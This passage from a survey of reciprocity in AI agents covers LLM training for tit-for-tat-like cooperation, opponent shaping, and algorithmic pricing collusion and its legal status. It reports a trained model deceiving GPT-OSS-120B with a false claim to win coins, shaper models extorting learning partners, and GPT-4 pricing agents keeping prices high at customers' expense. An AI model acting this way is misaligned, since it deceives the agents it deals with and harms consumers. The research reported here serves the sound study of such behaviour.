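Copies of Qwen 2.5 7B trained with the full method averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, which is almost full cooperation. Without the added term, they averaged 1.0. The copies also played half their training games against earlier versions of themselves. This made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma but kept them from collapsing into greedy play in Split No-Comm.

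The researchers also tried telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the other two games, even though the prompts explained what cooperating and defecting meant in each. A more capable model might follow such instructions better than this one, which dates from 2024.

### Defectors, cooperators and learners

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model lost only the first round to a constant defector, as tit-for-tat does. For the other games, Piche and colleagues report scores that can be compared on the measures used for amTFT: SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC.

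| Strategy | Split No-Comm: SelfMatch | Split No-Comm: Safety | Split No-Comm: IncentC | Trust-and-Split: SelfMatch | Trust-and-Split: Safety | Trust-and-Split: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | about 128 | −14.2 | about −14 | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Greedy | 82.5 | 0 | −14.2 | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | −0.5 | 16.2 | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

Greedy partners gain almost nothing from the trained models and would earn more by cooperating. The models therefore have the main benefits of tit-for-tat in games where a move is a proposal, or a message followed by a proposal.

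These averages include the training runs that ended in greedy play, two of the eight in Split No-Comm and two in Trust-and-Split. Excluding those runs would raise SelfMatch to about 119 and 46, respectively, close to full cooperation.

Including the failed runs in the averages also makes the method look more exploitative than it is. Paired with cooperators, the trained models averaged 134 to their partners' 103 in Split No-Comm and 45 to 37 in Trust-and-Split. If the failed runs played like the greedy agents, the successful ones averaged about 131 to 114 in the first game and treated cooperators equally in the second.

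A harder test is to train a new model to beat a fixed one. In Trust-and-Split, a learner began exploiting GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to insist that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. A single run against GPT-5 Nano gave a similar result. When the fixed partner was a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner came to cooperate instead.

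This result repeats amTFT's success as a teacher, but teaching is fairly easy in Trust-and-Split. A player who cheats a cooperator gains little, because the extra coins are worth only 1 each to the cheater. A game with a larger temptation to cheat would be a harder test of the model's retaliation.

The method also needs both players' rewards during training, but not afterwards, so a developer could train a model against its own copies and then deploy it among strangers. However, Piche and colleagues got the method to work only on Qwen 2.5 models. When they tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed answers. Lee and colleagues tried six times to reproduce Advantage Alignment with small agents and failed each time, which is another reason to doubt that it is dependable yet.

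### Shaping a partner for one's own gain

Opponent shaping doesn't always produce reciprocity. Garcia Segura and colleagues used it to train Gemma2-2b-it, the model Tennant and colleagues had used, to exploit a partner that was still learning. Their method, ShapeLLM, groups training into trials of five games with 20 rounds each. The partner, another copy of Gemma, updates after every game to raise its own score. The shaper updates only after all five, so it learns from how its behaviour in one game changed its partner in later ones. Its prompt includes the latest moves and how often each outcome has occurred during the trial.

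In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up with 1 point per round each. The shaper averaged 3.96 against an ordinary learner, which got 0.10. Against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, shapers averaged 3.97. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, so the shapers earned more than any agent could by always cooperating.

No fixed strategy could earn this much from a partner that played its best reply. The results imply payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a partner can guarantee itself 1 point per round by always defecting. If the partner always cooperated, the shaper would have to cooperate in a third of the rounds to leave it with 1 point on average, and would itself average 3.67. The learning partner earned less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner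 cooperating, and finally withdrew almost all of it. By then the partner had probably almost stopped trying defection, so it had little chance to discover that defecting would earn it more.

Piche and colleagues trained their models mainly against copies that were learning by the same method, whereas the shaper's partner never tried to influence it in return. In earlier experiments with small agents, LOLA likewise learned tit-for-tat against itself, while M-FOS learned extortion against naive learners. A model with fixed weights can't undergo the gradual retraining that made the shaper's partner easy to exploit. But it may still adapt during a game, and Weis and colleagues found that this can be enough to make an agent vulnerable to extortion.

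A shaper can also teach cooperation if its own reward favours cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues made joint cooperation the shaper's best outcome, without changing the partner's payoffs, both players learned to cooperate in every run. The shaper's reward still has to be chosen carefully, because rewarding it for the sum of both players' points led to an equilibrium in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

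### Forgiveness through messages

Letting models message each other can make them more forgiving without further training. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), a model with a neutral persona played harsh versions of tit-for-tat when it couldn't send messages. After both players had defected, it returned to cooperation 9% of the time. With messages, it did so 22% of the time and played closer to forgiving versions of tit-for-tat.

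If two such players acted independently, the chance that at least one would offer cooperation after a joint defection would rise from about 17% to 39% per round. The researchers argue that a cooperative agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from deliberate exploitation. Honest messages help it do this, but another persona kept defecting almost constantly with or without messages. An agent that forgives whenever its partner offers an excuse would be easy to exploit.

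### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent models from causing serious harm to "users or others". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. It calls for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Under this approach, an agent deciding whether to forgive a supplier's broken promise would start from what its user wants.

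*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes a conditional rule about other agents. As reproduced in a forum post, *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, the rule is that Claude should be courteous to AI agents it isn't working for if they "maintain basic courtesy also". Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it should use context to decide how to treat them. This resembles reciprocity, but it leaves the response to a discourteous agent to Claude's judgement.

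That fits the document's general preference for judgement over strict rules. But Askell and colleagues see a case for firm rules where their absence would give others an incentive to manipulate the model. Tit-for-tat is such a rule, since its partner has a reason to cooperate only if retaliation is predictable.

Honesty, however, is close to unconditional. Askell and colleagues want Claude to basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that it is in an "unusually repeated game", where a single lie can damage trust well beyond one conversation. This limits how Claude may retaliate. In the tit-for-tat prompt for Trust-and-Split, defecting meant both lying about one's hand and claiming all ten coins. A model that followed Anthropic's guidance could respond to a cheat by claiming the coins, but it would still have to tell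 the truth about its hand.

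## Pricing algorithms: learned reciprocity that harms customers

Axelrod warned that firms can cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Many firms now leave pricing to software, and economists have studied whether it can learn to cooperate in this way without being instructed to.

### The market as a prisoner's dilemma

Much of this research uses the market model from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply, and they set their prices at the same time. Customers choose one product or neither, and the cheaper seller attracts more of them but not all. If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged about 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both products would set.

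If only these two prices are available, the model's demand formula gives a seller the following profits per 100 potential customers:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.92 | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

These payoffs meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. When both sellers move from the low price to the high one, together they gain about 23, while customers lose about 39 by the standard measure for this kind of demand. Customers who still buy pay more, and the share who buy nothing rises from 6% to 27%.

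### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learners, like those in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, as sellers with 15 prices to choose from. Each seller remembered only the two prices from the previous period, and the sellers couldn't communicate. They began by choosing prices at random and explored less and less over time. A session ended once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

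The researchers measured the result as a profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It was 85% in the main case and ranged from 70% to 90% across learning settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

Sellers can earn high profits without reciprocating if they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. To test for reciprocity, Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, which is the weight sellers give to future profits. In theory, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is above about 0.4. At 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and much of that could come from the coarse set of prices. Sellers with no memory, which can't retaliate, also priced almost competitively.

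The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. In pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first seller, now following its strategy again, also charged a low price. Both then gradually raised their prices, and in most cases the punishment ended within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

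In Axelrod's terms, this behavior looks both retaliatory and forgiving. The researchers never observed grim trigger, probably because sellers that explore eventually undercut each other by chance, and grim trigger would then have kept their prices low. The pattern is closer to win-stay, lose-shift than to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player that had cheated would return to the high price while its rival punished it, but here both sellers charged low prices and then raised them again together.

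### Does retaliation keep prices high?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same response to a price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the pairs, much as it had after an undercut, even though a reciprocator has no reason to punish a partner for cooperating more.

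The return to high prices doesn't necessarily indicate forgiveness either. In 89% of pairs, the two sellers' strategies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 possible combinations of previous prices, so these pairs would have recovered from a disturbance whatever caused it.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether retaliation made cheating unprofitable. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when the rival's strategy was held fixed, a seller's best possible plan, which could involve many price changes, raised its profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, the gain was still 10.4%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the sellers stop exploring and never try the more profitable plans.

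In another test, the trained sellers faced a grim trigger player that started by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good. The researchers also wrote two reciprocal strategies by hand, one forgiving and one unforgiving, with the same one-period memory as the sellers. The sellers could therefore have represented a reciprocal rule but didn't learn one.

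These tests are strong evidence that the response to a forced price cut doesn't establish reciprocity. They don't rule out retaliation entirely, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that it may deter simple one-period cuts. The tests also covered only sellers that cared a great deal about the future. The fall in profits that Calvano and colleagues found among short-sighted sellers is easier to explain if expected retaliation helps keep prices high, though customers pay those prices whatever sustains them.

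### Long training and familiar rivals

The main practical objection is that these sellers need very long training against the same rival. At medium settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take several years even if they changed prices every few minutes. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) argues that firms probably can't let algorithms learn this way in a real market and would have to train them beforehand. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

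Training beforehand creates another problem because the seller will then meet rivals it has never faced. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. As the sellers kept learning, the profit gain recovered much of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and measured prices on a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The average was 0.67 for sellers trained together and 0.13 for sellers trained separately. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, can cooperate from the first round with any strategy that never defects first.

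Later work partly answers the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn high prices much faster in the same kind of market, and that each seller's strategy is a best reply to the other's. This happened in only some runs. Sellers may not need the same software either, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

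Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers remembered only their own last price. These sellers kept prices high even in unfamiliar settings. They couldn't see what their rivals charged, so they can't have been reciprocating.

### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need the long training because they can set prices from written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in essentially the same market for 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or say that its rival was a computer.

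The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, though neither wording would look suspicious to a firm or a regulator. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the undercutting prompt and were substantially higher with the profit prompt, which brought the sellers close to monopoly profits.

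The models' written plans sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. Its price rose by about 0.04 on average. Avoiding retaliation therefore seems to be one reason for the high prices, though probably a minor one. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, which may have contributed to the increase.

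The sellers retaliated only weakly. With the profit prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, the other cut its own by only about 1 cent on average in the next period, whereas a seller copying its rival's last price would have cut the full 10 cents. Even with the rival's response building up over time, a seller that permanently lowered its price from 1.80 to 1.60 would earn about 6% more under the model's demand formula. These are average responses to ordinary price changes, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But as with the Q-learners, the sellers may have kept prices high without making undercutting unprofitable.

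Fish and colleagues also told the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make cooperation harder to sustain. Average prices barely changed, and the models wrote about price wars more often. This was a mild test, because the instruction didn't specify how much less later profits should count, but it suggests that designers can't rely on such an instruction to restore competition.

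When one seller had the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both still priced above the competitive level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt earned more. The behaviour persisted when the researchers repeated the main experiment in February 2026 with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers achieved about 43% of the possible profit gain.

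### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing patterns typical of such software. Most of these changes occurred around 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins (the gap between price and cost). To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at company headquarters to isolate the part of each station's adoption that didn't depend on local conditions. Margins rose after adoption, but not at stations with a local monopoly. In a 2020 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins in two-station markets didn't change when only one station adopted the software but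 rose by 28% when both did.

If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, the monopoly stations should have benefited too. They did not, and together with the result for pairs, this is good evidence that the software weakened competition.

The rise in margins is at most indirect evidence that the algorithms learned to reciprocate. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* interprets the gradual increase as a sign of learning, but the timescale doesn't match that of the Q-learners. The software might also have followed a rule its developers wrote for responding quickly to rivals. Nobody forced a station to change its price and watched the reaction, and prices observed in normal trading don't reveal how an algorithm would respond to a cut that never happens. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could obtain the software and run such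 tests.

### What the law covers

Even if an authority showed that two algorithms reciprocate, it might have no case. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing, requires an agreement between competitors. Sellers like those in the simulations learn separately, without making any agreement.

Two recent appeals over Cendyn's hotel pricing software had different outcomes. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had independently licensed price-recommendation software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit allowed a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels sent confidential price and occupancy data to the software, which combined it to recommend rates, and that the hotels followed the recommendations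 90% of the time.

The Third Circuit still requires an agreement. It repeated that parallel behaviour isn't enough by itself, because competitors may act alike while each pursues its own interest. It decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a finding of conspiracy. According to A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, the alleged pooling of confidential data is a significant difference between the cases.

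The US Justice Department has a similar focus. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a senior official told companies in September 2026 to find out what data go into their pricing tools and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. A company could follow this advice and still use an algorithm that keeps prices high by responding to public prices.

### Whose payoffs count

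A designer can't leave this problem to the law, because several methods for building reciprocal agents would make it worse. The cooperative policy in amTFT maximises the players' combined reward. If the players are two sellers and the reward is profit, that policy charges the monopoly price, and the agent treats the other seller's discount as defection and punishes it.

Including customers' payoffs reverses which price counts as cooperation, while the retaliation rule stays the same. In the two-price market above, the high price costs customers 16 more than the sellers gain, so an agent trained on everyone's payoffs would keep the price low and have no reason to punish a rival for doing the same.

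Whether reciprocity is desirable depends on whom the resulting cooperation harms. If a company's agent and a supplier reward each other for reliable deliveries, both gain, and customers probably do too. But if the agent rewards a competitor for keeping prices high, the two companies profit because customers pay more. One agent may deal with both suppliers and competitors, so its designer needs to specify with whom it should reciprocate.

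The sellers that remembered only their own prices still charged too much, so switching off reciprocity towards competitors isn't a complete remedy. A developer also has to test what prices the agents reach together, both with the rivals they trained with and with unfamiliar ones.
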